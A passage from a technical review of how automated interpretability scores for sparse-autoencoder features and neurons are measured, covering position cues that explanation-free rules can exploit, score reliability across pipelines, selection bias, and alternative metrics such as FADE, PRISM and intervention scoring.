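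The within-text correlation was 0.143 for GPT-4 and 0.165 for Jev, so both had some success at finding the active tokens within a text. Of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 in the pooled score, 0.010 comes from within texts and 0.027 from between them. Jev was a little better at picking out tokens, but its main advantage was in telling active texts from inactive ones.

### Building items without the cues

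Joining stored snippets into longer passages doesn't remove the position cue. When Chen joined four snippets at a time, the peaks fell at the centre of each snippet. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496, about the same as Jev's 0.476.

Cutting new 64-token windows from ordinary web text worked better. Chen used these windows in a simulation test of 49 SAE features, with the peak activation at a random position in each activating window. A first version drew the position from whatever range the surrounding text allowed. This put too many peaks near the ends of the windows, so Chen discarded it before scoring anything.

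Test items also need correct activations. GPT-2's internal state is far larger at the first position of a text than at other positions, and a special start token normally occupies that position. When Chen left out the start token, the first real token took on the large state instead, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when the start token was included.

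On the new windows, no fixed position helped much. The mean correlations were:

| Prediction | Mean score, 49 features |
|---|---|
| Jev, the feature's own explanation | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the feature's own explanation | 0.194 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each text | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |
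| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |

Jev meets Chen's standard by a wide margin. It also outscores the two predictions that rely on the true activations, which no real rule could use. About 0.285 of its score comes from within texts and 0.045 from between texts. Llama also clearly beats the shared position rule, but not the rule that chooses a position separately for each feature.

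Jev warrants caution, partly because its training data and architecture are undisclosed, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of models of this type. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) also raises the possibility that such a model chooses answers by their names instead of their definitions. But the answer options were the same for real and shuffled explanations, so a preference for certain names can't account for the difference between 0.331 and 0.013. Two open models of the same type scored close to zero on OpenAI's neurons, no better than with shuffled explanations, so Jev's result shows only that a scorer can meet the standard.

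Chen designed a fix for fuzzing but did not build it. Each negative would get its marks from a randomly chosen positive for the same feature, in a snippet of the same length. The marks would then have the same distribution in both classes, so by the bound above, rules that use only the marks would score at chance. No one has built such items yet, so there is no clean fuzzing score to compare with the clean simulation score.

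Matched marks might still leave cues that depend on the marks and the text together. Copied marks would sometimes land on a comma or half a word, while the marks on a positive fall where the feature fires, so a scorer might tell them apart without the explanation. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this kind of gap for language inference by putting half of a code in the premise and half in the hypothesis, so that only the two together gave away the answer. The paper found something similar in real data, where adding only the last noun of the premise raised the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the noun should be useless to a person.

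Chen's remaining recommendation is to report the within-text part of simulation scores. This requires no new test items, because researchers can calculate that part from any stored predictions, as Chen did with GPT-4's predictions from 2023.

### Whether scorers use the cues

Scorers don't necessarily exploit every cue that a rule could exploit. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this for natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 items that a simple model could answer, in most cases without the full context, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model trained on the full items answered at least 75% of the rewritten items correctly for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. It had learned to use the context even though its training data often made that unnecessary.

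Chen's data contain a few comparable items, in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three scorers each judged 11 positives without a mark on the centre token and five negatives with one. A scorer that followed the rule would reject the positives and accept the negatives. The three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 positives and rejected all the negatives. They accepted between 69% and 79% of the other positives, so a missing centre mark did not seem to make them more likely to reject a positive. However, 16 items per scorer are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the five negatives depend on the inferred seed.

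The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. The scorers tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The count may have influenced the scorers, or features that fire sharply on one or two tokens may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

Chen's standard is therefore stricter than a test of whether the scorer used the explanation. Gemini's 0.864 could come entirely from reading explanations and would still fail, because a rule scores higher on the same items. Failing means that the score alone can't establish whether Gemini used the explanations. Rerunning the stored items with shuffled explanations would help establish this, and so would testing on a large set of items where the cues point to the wrong answer.

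The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data, because they can learn any pattern that predicts the answer. Chen trained a small model on stored snippets from 360 features to predict which tokens fire. It scored 0.526 on 100 new features, but the same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new windows, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193. Shuffling the explanations cut its score by about two-thirds, so it had learned to use them to some extent, but much of what it had learned did not carry over to ordinary text.

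### Whether the cues change rankings

Inflated scores matter less if the features still rank in the same order. Chen used Jev's simulation scores for 49 features to test whether they do, and decided beforehand what would count as harm. If the position cue distorted the ranking, Jev's scores on the stored snippets should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the new windows.

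The stored scores correlated more strongly with the scores on the new windows than with the centre rule (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.51). They were higher than the new-window scores for 44 of the 49 features, with an average of 0.478 against 0.331, but the ranking was broadly similar. Even the difference in level may not be due to the cue, because the stored snippets are also shorter and include a smaller share of texts on which the feature does not activate.

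This result counts against the stronger reading of Chen's paper, that published feature rankings are wrong. But the test could have missed a moderate distortion. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings that mixed scores from the centre rule with scores from the new windows, it reliably detected the distortion only if the centre rule had a weight of at least 0.7. The test also covers only one scorer, one SAE and one of the three cues.

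A second test compared explanations of the same feature to see whether the cue changes which one scores highest. For 36 of the 49 features, the same explanation scored highest on both the stored snippets and the new windows. The top explanation changed for the other 13, but that doesn't show that the cue matters, because it changed about as often between two halves of the same set of texts. With so few texts per feature, Jev's scores were too noisy to show whether the cue has an effect.

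### Looking for the best rule

Beating the best explanation-free rule means little if nobody has looked hard for good rules. Chen tried a handful of rules, chosen by reading each pipeline's code, and found two of the most effective only after seeing the data. A new pipeline could easily contain a cue that nobody has thought of.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) search more systematically in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, which concerns questions about images and videos. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, this training raised the model's score without video from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of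 the counting questions is "2".

Training the text-only model revealed cues that testing it without training had missed. Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions as on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

For fuzzing, the equivalent would be to train a small classifier on the number and positions of the marks for 400 of Chen's 500 features and test it on the other 100. Its score would be a lower bound on how well the items can be answered from the marks alone, since a better classifier might score higher. It would also be a demanding baseline, because the classifier learns from the correct answers to other items, which a scorer working from a prompt never receives.

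## How far scores depend on the pipeline, and what selection does to them

Removing such cues makes a test fairer, but scores still depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature, such as the corpus, the random draw of snippets, and the models that write and apply the explanation. If these choices change scores more than real differences do, a difference between two papers' scores mostly reflects their pipelines. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested this by scoring features repeatedly while changing one choice at a time.

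### Changing one choice at a time

The experiments used SAEs for two subject models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment. Each explanation got four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the texts that express it clearly also have the highest activations. The researchers varied four things:

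- The corpus was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- The draw was one of five random sets of ten snippets, taken from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

A new corpus or draw also produces a new explanation, because the explainer is given different snippets. Only the paraphrases keep the explanation's meaning fixed. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Another experiment compared three SAE designs with everything else held constant.

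The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

Here σ²(between) is the variance of the stable differences between features, and σ²(within) is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means the scores contain no stable differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The paper follows a convention in which values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

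A low ICC can result from features having similar true scores, as well as from noisy measurement. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80. With the same error, the ICC drops to 0.50 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The other measure is how much two lists of top features overlap, such as the ten highest-scoring features under each of two conditions. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The paper divides this by the overlap expected by chance, which is about k / (2N − k) for the top k of N features. With 239 features and lists of ten, the overlap expected by chance is 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have an overlap of 1/19, or about 2.5 times chance.

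### What moved the scores

The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus:

| Choice changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

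For simulation and detection, rewording an explanation changes which features rank in the top ten far less than a new draw does. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from different wordings share about seven features for simulation and nine for detection. Lists from two draws share less than one feature on average for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Anyone who picked ten features to study from a single draw would probably have picked almost entirely different ones from another.

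Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the steadiest score overall and that fuzzing is unreliable under every change. But their fuzzing scores on the Pile averaged only 0.56 for Pythia and 0.52 for Apertus, barely better than guessing, while Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. If a scorer can hardly do the task, its scores contain few real differences to reproduce. The result is therefore good evidence against this version of fuzzing but weaker evidence against versions that work better.

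Detection has a similar problem with draws. The test uses ten positives and ten negatives, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation across features was about 0.05, so features typically differed by about one answer. Many must have been tied near tenth place, which makes the top-ten list partly arbitrary. In the paraphrase experiment, the detection scores were two to three times as spread out, which makes a high ICC easier to reach. Some of the contrast between the draw and wording rows therefore comes from the spread of the scores.

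### A closer look at the draws

The paper says that average scores stay stable while individual features move around. This holds for detection, which averaged between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws on Pythia, and for fuzzing. It doesn't hold for simulation:

| Draw | Mean simulation score, Pythia | Mean simulation score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
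| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

If snippets were drawn independently for each feature, an average over 239 features would vary by only about 0.02 between draws. These averages vary by more than 0.6, and the draws rank in the same order for two unrelated models, so something must have affected all the features in a draw alike. One plausible cause is a shared random seed, which would select snippets with the same activation ranks, in the same order, for every feature.

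The ICC for draws counts such a common shift as noise, so it probably understates how reliable simulation and purity would be with independent draws. But a common shift can't change which features rank highest, and the top-ten lists overlapped about as little as chance would predict, so the order of the features is unstable too.

New explanations account for less than half of the variation in scores between draws. One Pythia feature had nearly identical explanations in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Three were printed with exactly the same wording, yet their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so the difference must come from the test snippets. The printed simulation prompt asks for one number per text instead of one per token. A correlation over ten or twenty numbers has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so large swings are unsurprising.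 OpenAI's version used 640 tokens per neuron, so these results are weak evidence about how stable it is.

Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate. Another Pythia feature was explained as bacterial species on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and as computer viruses on GitHub code (0.79), and each explanation may be right for its own corpus. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text, so subject matter can't be the only cause of the differences.

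### Pipeline against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the variance in scores among its sources. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50%, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the SAE design for 2%. SAE design's largest share is 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 46%. The percentages in the paper's main text differ somewhat from those in its appendix, but in both, the pipeline accounts for more of the variance than the SAE design.

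These shares add up to about 100% without counting stable differences between features, so they divide only the variation caused by the five choices. They also depend on how much the researchers varied each choice. The corpora range from encyclopedia articles to source code, while the three SAE designs were trained on the same layer and were similar in size. A more varied set of SAEs would probably have given SAE design a larger share.

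On Apertus, detection scores for one SAE differed as much between two experiments as they did between SAE designs. In the comparison of designs, that SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged 0.62. In the explainer experiment, it also averaged 0.62, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, so its higher score in the first comparison doesn't clearly show that its design is better.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features on several independent draws and reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) or the overlap of the top features alongside the average. Explanations stayed similar even when scores changed a lot, so comparing explanations instead doesn't work as a check, though it would take less compute.

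### The same explanation with a different scorer

Their study didn't vary the scorer, but a different scorer can give a different score for the same explanation and test texts. Paulo and colleagues compared scorers and found that more capable ones usually give higher scores, though the gain depends on the task.

Ability at the task matters more than size. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict neuron activations from descriptions. They then compared it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that used OpenAI's simulation prompt, on the same descriptions of 100 neurons:

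| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted, 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Changing the simulator changes the average score by more than 0.2, while the automated and human descriptions differ by at most 0.06. The automated descriptions score higher with both simulators, but an explanation that scores 0.5 with one simulator is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 with another.

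### Choosing the highest score

Noise in the scores has a further effect when researchers write several explanations for a feature and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose five candidates are all truly worth 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. Some will score above 0.80 by luck and others below it, and the winner is the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected score is

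true score + e × standard error

where e is the average of the largest of k random values from a standard bell curve. For five candidates e is 1.16, so the winner appears to score about 0.86. The effect grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates, all worth 0.80 | Winner's expected score | Expected score on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
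| 50 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Researchers can remove this selection bias by scoring the winning explanation again on test cases that weren't used to choose it, which takes only one more score per feature. The new score is still noisy, but selection no longer inflates it. Researchers must then report it whatever it is, because choosing another candidate after a disappointing result would reintroduce the bias.

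Selection is still worthwhile when the candidates' true scores differ. Suppose those scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same standard deviation as the error. The winner of five will then appear to score 0.88 and should score about 0.84 on a fresh test, so half of its apparent lead over the average candidate is real. In general, the share of the lead that remains on a fresh test equals the reliability of the scores, calculated like the ICC but between candidates instead of between features.

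The inflation is smaller if all candidates are scored on the same test items, because their scores then share some of the error. Inflation also affects lists of the best features in an SAE. When the ICC between draws is near zero, we can expect almost all of a top feature's lead to disappear on the next draw.

### Selecting and training on scores

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used this kind of selection to describe all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, separately for positive and negative activations, and they used the fine-tuned simulator to pick the best based on 20 top excerpts and five random ones. This cost about $0.046 per neuron.

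Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", a description listing the fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01. When scores differ this much, luck is less likely to decide which candidate wins. When the researchers rescored the winners for 100 neurons on fresh excerpts, the two scores differed by only 0.04 on average, and the fresh score was often slightly lower. The comparison with human descriptions in the table above used such fresh excerpts, so inflation from selection doesn't explain the automated method's lead. However, the automated method had 25 candidates per neuron, while the human expert had an average of three.

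The gains from extra candidates shrink quickly. Choi and colleagues trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions, and it then needed only 50 candidates to reach a score that had taken 150 before.

Training can also make the explainer and simulator depend on each other. The simulator learned from descriptions that a similar explainer had written, including some that an earlier version of the simulator had scored highest. Choi and colleagues warn that it may have learned links between wording and activations that people can't interpret, and so may give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to people. The prompted 70B model had no such training, and it scored the automated description higher for 65 of the 100 neurons, compared with 75 for the fine-tuned simulator. Most of the automated descriptions' advantage therefore doesn't depend on such links, though some of it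 may.

*SAEExplainer* uses scores more directly in training. An explainer model writes several candidate explanations of a feature, and another model writes texts based on each one. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The explainer learns to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to a lower-scoring one, then writes new candidates for a second round.

On new features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of texts written from the trained model's explanations activated the feature strongly enough to count. The figure was 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations and 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations. This measure closely resembles the training reward. On a separate measure of how well explanations capture activating text, the trained model only tied with GPT-5 in that layer and trailed it by two points in another. It led on both measures for Llama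 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, so its gains are not limited to what the reward measures.

Because the reward counts only the highest activation, an explanation that names a few strings the feature responds to can earn a high reward even if it misses most of the feature's activity. For example, the trained model's explanation for the feature about the programming language Dart names particular library files. Training on this reward does not encourage an explainer to describe what else activates a feature.

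*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's ratings instead of prediction scores to select training data. Its model takes a feature's decoder direction as input and generates an explanation without any text examples. The training data came from Neuronpedia explanations, many of which were poor. The researchers inspected 200 random features of a Gemma 3 27B SAE and found no coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. The existing explanations were accurate for 23 of the other 45 features (11.5% of the full sample).

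They therefore kept only features for which a judge model rated the examples as consistent and the explanation as specific and well supported. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's explanation on 52% of unseen features that passed this filter, and on 56% of those that passed a stricter one. Neither figure covers ordinary features, most of which would probably fail the filter. The agreement judge also accepts explanations broader or narrower than the reference. It would count "the word stop" as agreeing with "stop after don't", so this measure can't replace a prediction test.

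### A ceiling or a preferred style

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied what happens when an agent can see the scores as it works. They first checked delphi's explanations of 50 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE against their own quality criteria, and 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature's effect on the model's next word would have explained it better. Two were wrong, including one that described tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings". The other three were unclear or wordy, and one used 89 words to list markers of dates and times.

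They then built an agent that could look up activations, write texts to test its ideas, change a feature's strength while the model generated text, and score its own drafts. On 27 features, it did slightly worse than delphi, and both beat human experts by a wide margin:

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
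| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary gives 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi, but the human figure is for detection alone and the others are averages of three scores. Comparing averages reduces the humans' deficit to about 14 to 16 points.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit how much better methods can raise scores, because many SAE features respond to several things or have exceptions that no short explanation can cover. In support of this, the agent's and delphi's scores correlated at 0.81 across features. The best score for each feature also averaged 92% when the feature's activations were concentrated on one token, but only 77% when they were spread over many.

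Alternatively, the scorer may reward one style of explanation. The agent's behaviour fits this. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation for a gain of two points. It seldom used the tool for studying effects on output, because the findings didn't raise its score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest score beat both methods, although some of that lead may be selection inflation.

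A ceiling can explain why the best scores fall for difficult features, but not why the human experts scored so much lower than the other methods. On the five features with the most concentrated activations, where the ceiling should matter least, the humans averaged 70% and the agent 92%. The humans nearly matched the others on embedding scores, which mostly reflect subject matter. Their explanations seem to have named the right topic but added conditions that were wrong or that the scorer could not apply.

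Other comparisons suggest that the scores of human explanations depend on how people write them. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations scored almost the same as a model's on fuzzing and detection. At Transluce, the human expert worked from the same excerpts as the explainer, could revise each description after seeing its score, and came within 0.06 of the automated method's score. The experts in the agent study looked for edge cases and effects on output, and they had the largest deficit. This pattern is only suggestive because the features, scorers and tasks all differed, but it fits a preference for short descriptions of typical examples better than a ceiling.

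A direct test would have people use both sets of explanations to predict activations on the same texts. If people predicted more accurately with the experts' explanations, the low scores would be due to the scorer. If they still predicted less accurately, the added conditions would be wrong or too hard for anyone to apply.

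## What a score does and does not say about the feature

The human experts' low scores could come from their explanations or from the scorer, and most low scores are similarly ambiguous. The explanation may be wrong, the scorer may be unable to apply it, or the feature may respond to several unrelated things. A feature may also have a clear effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in the text that activates it. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which is probably hard to recognise from the text so far.

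### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four measures that respond to different faults:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the explanation, and the measure is how well the feature's activations separate them from random natural text.
- Responsiveness: the model rates natural texts by how clearly they express the explanation, and the measure is how well the activations separate the clear cases from the texts that don't express it.
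- Purity: using the same ratings, the measure is whether the strongest activations all fall on texts that fit the explanation.
- Faithfulness: the researchers change the feature's activation while the subject model writes, and measure how much more often the output expresses the explanation.

Clarity and Responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent something by a negative activation. It also means that an explanation can score well by being wrong in a consistent direction, since an AUROC of 0.1 gives 0.8. Purity is the average precision over all possible activation thresholds. Faithfulness is

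max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of outputs that express the explanation when the feature is set to zero, and R lists the shares at other settings. If the share rises from 5% to at most 24%, Faithfulness is 0.19 / 0.95, or 0.20.

One SAE feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Texts written from that explanation don't activate the feature strongly, so Clarity is low. Responsiveness and Purity are high because the explanation is close to the right one, and better wording should raise Clarity too. Another feature fires on "each" but also on so many unrelated words that no short explanation would cover them all, which lowers Purity as well as Clarity.

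The averages for one layer of Gemma 2 2B also help to separate the causes:

| Features | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | *FADE*'s | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | *FADE*'s | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia's | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

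The second and third rows use the same SAE, so the difference in Clarity must come mainly from the explanations. The comparison is biased towards *FADE*'s explanations, though, because the researchers had used the four measures to improve their prompt. The near-zero Faithfulness of neurons is also hard to interpret, since the measure can't detect a neuron that suppresses a concept.

Errors by the rating model can also distort the score. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, while Llama 3.2 1B agreed on only 21%.

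Puri and colleagues also examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that Transluce had explained. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better Clarity and Responsiveness than average, and worse Purity. A neuron with a high simulation score may therefore still activate strongly on text its explanation doesn't cover.

### Checking features and explanations in stages

Low Purity can mean that an explanation omits one of the feature's meanings, or that the feature has no consistent meaning. With *DECODE*, a visual tool for inspecting features, people make such judgments in three stages.

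Users compare features with similar decoder directions to find pairs that split one concept arbitrarily. An expert found one feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fires on "state". Both had accurate explanations, so scoring each feature separately would not have revealed the arbitrary split.

In the second stage, users look for a pattern in a feature's activating examples and compare it with explanations from three models and with the fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. If the explanations are inadequate, users decide why in the third stage. The explainers may have missed a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared ending, or in the context, such as a topic. If users see no pattern in the examples, they label the feature "noisy" and attribute the failure to the SAE.

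Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours labelling between 138 and 168 features or pairs by hand from an SAE with 16,384 features, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. Depending on the researcher, 45% to 51% of the features were labelled as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%. If these figures are right, a better explainer would fix few of the failures.

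The figures are uncertain because each researcher labelled only 16 to 25 noisy features by hand. The classifier's labels also agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the tool's developers had labelled with help from a language model. On that set, the average F1 over the five categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for labels assigned by hand and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. "Noisy" may also include features with several meanings or a simple effect on output, since the tool has no separate category for either.

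In the reference set, a rule based on scores alone, using the tool's default thresholds, classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Its pass mark was an average score of 0.35, which is below chance, so a stricter rule might have rejected more of these features.

### Several explanations for one feature

If a feature responds to several unrelated things, an explanation that names one of them will miss the others. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each feature five explanations. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations and groups them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then explains each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. The average similarity between the five explanations indicates whether the feature has one meaning or several.

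OpenAI listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly responding to a single thing, but the neuron's five explanations cover subjects as different as quantities, indefinite articles and opinions.

Kopf and colleagues tested each explanation by having a language model write ten texts from it, then comparing the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the mean AUROC. The single explanations for GPT-2 XL are OpenAI's, and the other explanations come from a method that also uses a feature's effect on the model's output.

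| Features | Single explanation | Average of the five | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The five explanations are no better on average than a single one for three of the four kinds of feature, and only 0.01 better for the fourth. The gains for neurons come from picking the best of the five, so they may be inflated by selection. With ten written texts, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.095, so the best of five equally good explanations would score about 0.76 by chance. The GPT-2 XL figure of 0.85 is well above that, so some clusters probably do have much better explanations than others. But the best explanation's score doesn't show that the five together cover the feature.

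The SAE features show no gain. Their scores may be too low, because the formula gives no credit for ties, such as when a feature activates on neither a written text nor a random one.

### High scores from untrained models

A feature whose explanation scores well may not reflect anything the subject model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector in place of every input token, so the same token got a different vector each time it occurred. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features per SAE and to score the explanations by fuzzing.

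For the largest model, the AUROC was about the same with trained and random weights, while the control stayed near chance. The difference between trained and random weights was larger in the smallest models. This fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

A likely reason is that a random model still treats each occurrence of a word in a similar way, so an SAE can find features for individual words. To check how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

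H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, and the result is in bits. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an H of 3. Entropy rose in later layers in trained models but stayed low in random models, whose features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

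The explanations of these features may still be correct. If a feature in a random model fires on every "stop", then "the word stop" predicts it perfectly and should score highly. But the result undermines the step from a high average score to the claim that an SAE has found something the model computes. Individual features may still reflect learning, especially if they depend on context, like the "stop" feature that fires only after "don't" or "won't". To support that claim, researchers can compare their scores with those from a randomised copy of the model or a token lookup table.

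Training the SAE raises the scores. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for features from a trained SAE, compared with 0.55 for features from an SAE with random weights. Training an SAE therefore finds regularities that an explainer can describe, but these may come from the text rather than from the subject model's training.

### Prediction is not causation

A feature in a trained model can also have predictable activations without affecting what the model does, so OpenAI treated ablation scoring as more fundamental than correlation scoring.

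Huang and colleagues tested for causal effects with interchange interventions, which move an activation from one run of the model to another. For example, they record a neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", then run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes this way.

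One neuron seldom controls an answer, so they also replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons. For each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, they chose three groups: neurons with the highest-scoring GPT-4 explanations that named the concept, random neurons, and neurons whose activations best tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. For numbers, they did better than random neurons but still far worse than the neurons that tracked the tokens. A high simulation score for an explanation that names a concept was therefore little help in finding the neurons that carry that concept.

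The token-tracking neurons help to interpret this failure. In the first layer, the best 20% of them produced 80% of the whole layer's effect, so the tasks could detect neurons that matter. These neurons were also selected by how well their activations followed the concept, which is a kind of prediction. Much of the failure therefore probably comes from inaccurate explanations, which the researchers had also found when testing precision and recall. The failure is weaker evidence that accurately explained neurons lack causal effects. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, but they tried only two tasks per concept.

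### Scoring the effect on output

Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, tests whether an explanation describes what a feature does to the model's output. They strengthen the feature while the subject model writes, and have a scorer compute how probable the explanation is given the resulting text. The score is

S = Eₓ[E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p(z | g)]

where x is a prompt, z is the explanation, and p is the scorer's probability. G_I(x) stands for the texts that the model writes with the intervention, and G(x) for those it writes without it. E is an average. For example, if the intervention raises the average log-probability of the explanation "reputation" from −9 to −7, S is 2. The explanation has then become about e², or 7.4, times as probable.

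A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same words, which would be easy to explain whatever the feature meant. To make scores comparable between features, the researchers therefore adjust each intervention until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Scores from an untrained SAE and from shuffled explanations were lower, which supports the method. Fuzzing and intervention scores were barely related in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low, and in the last layer.

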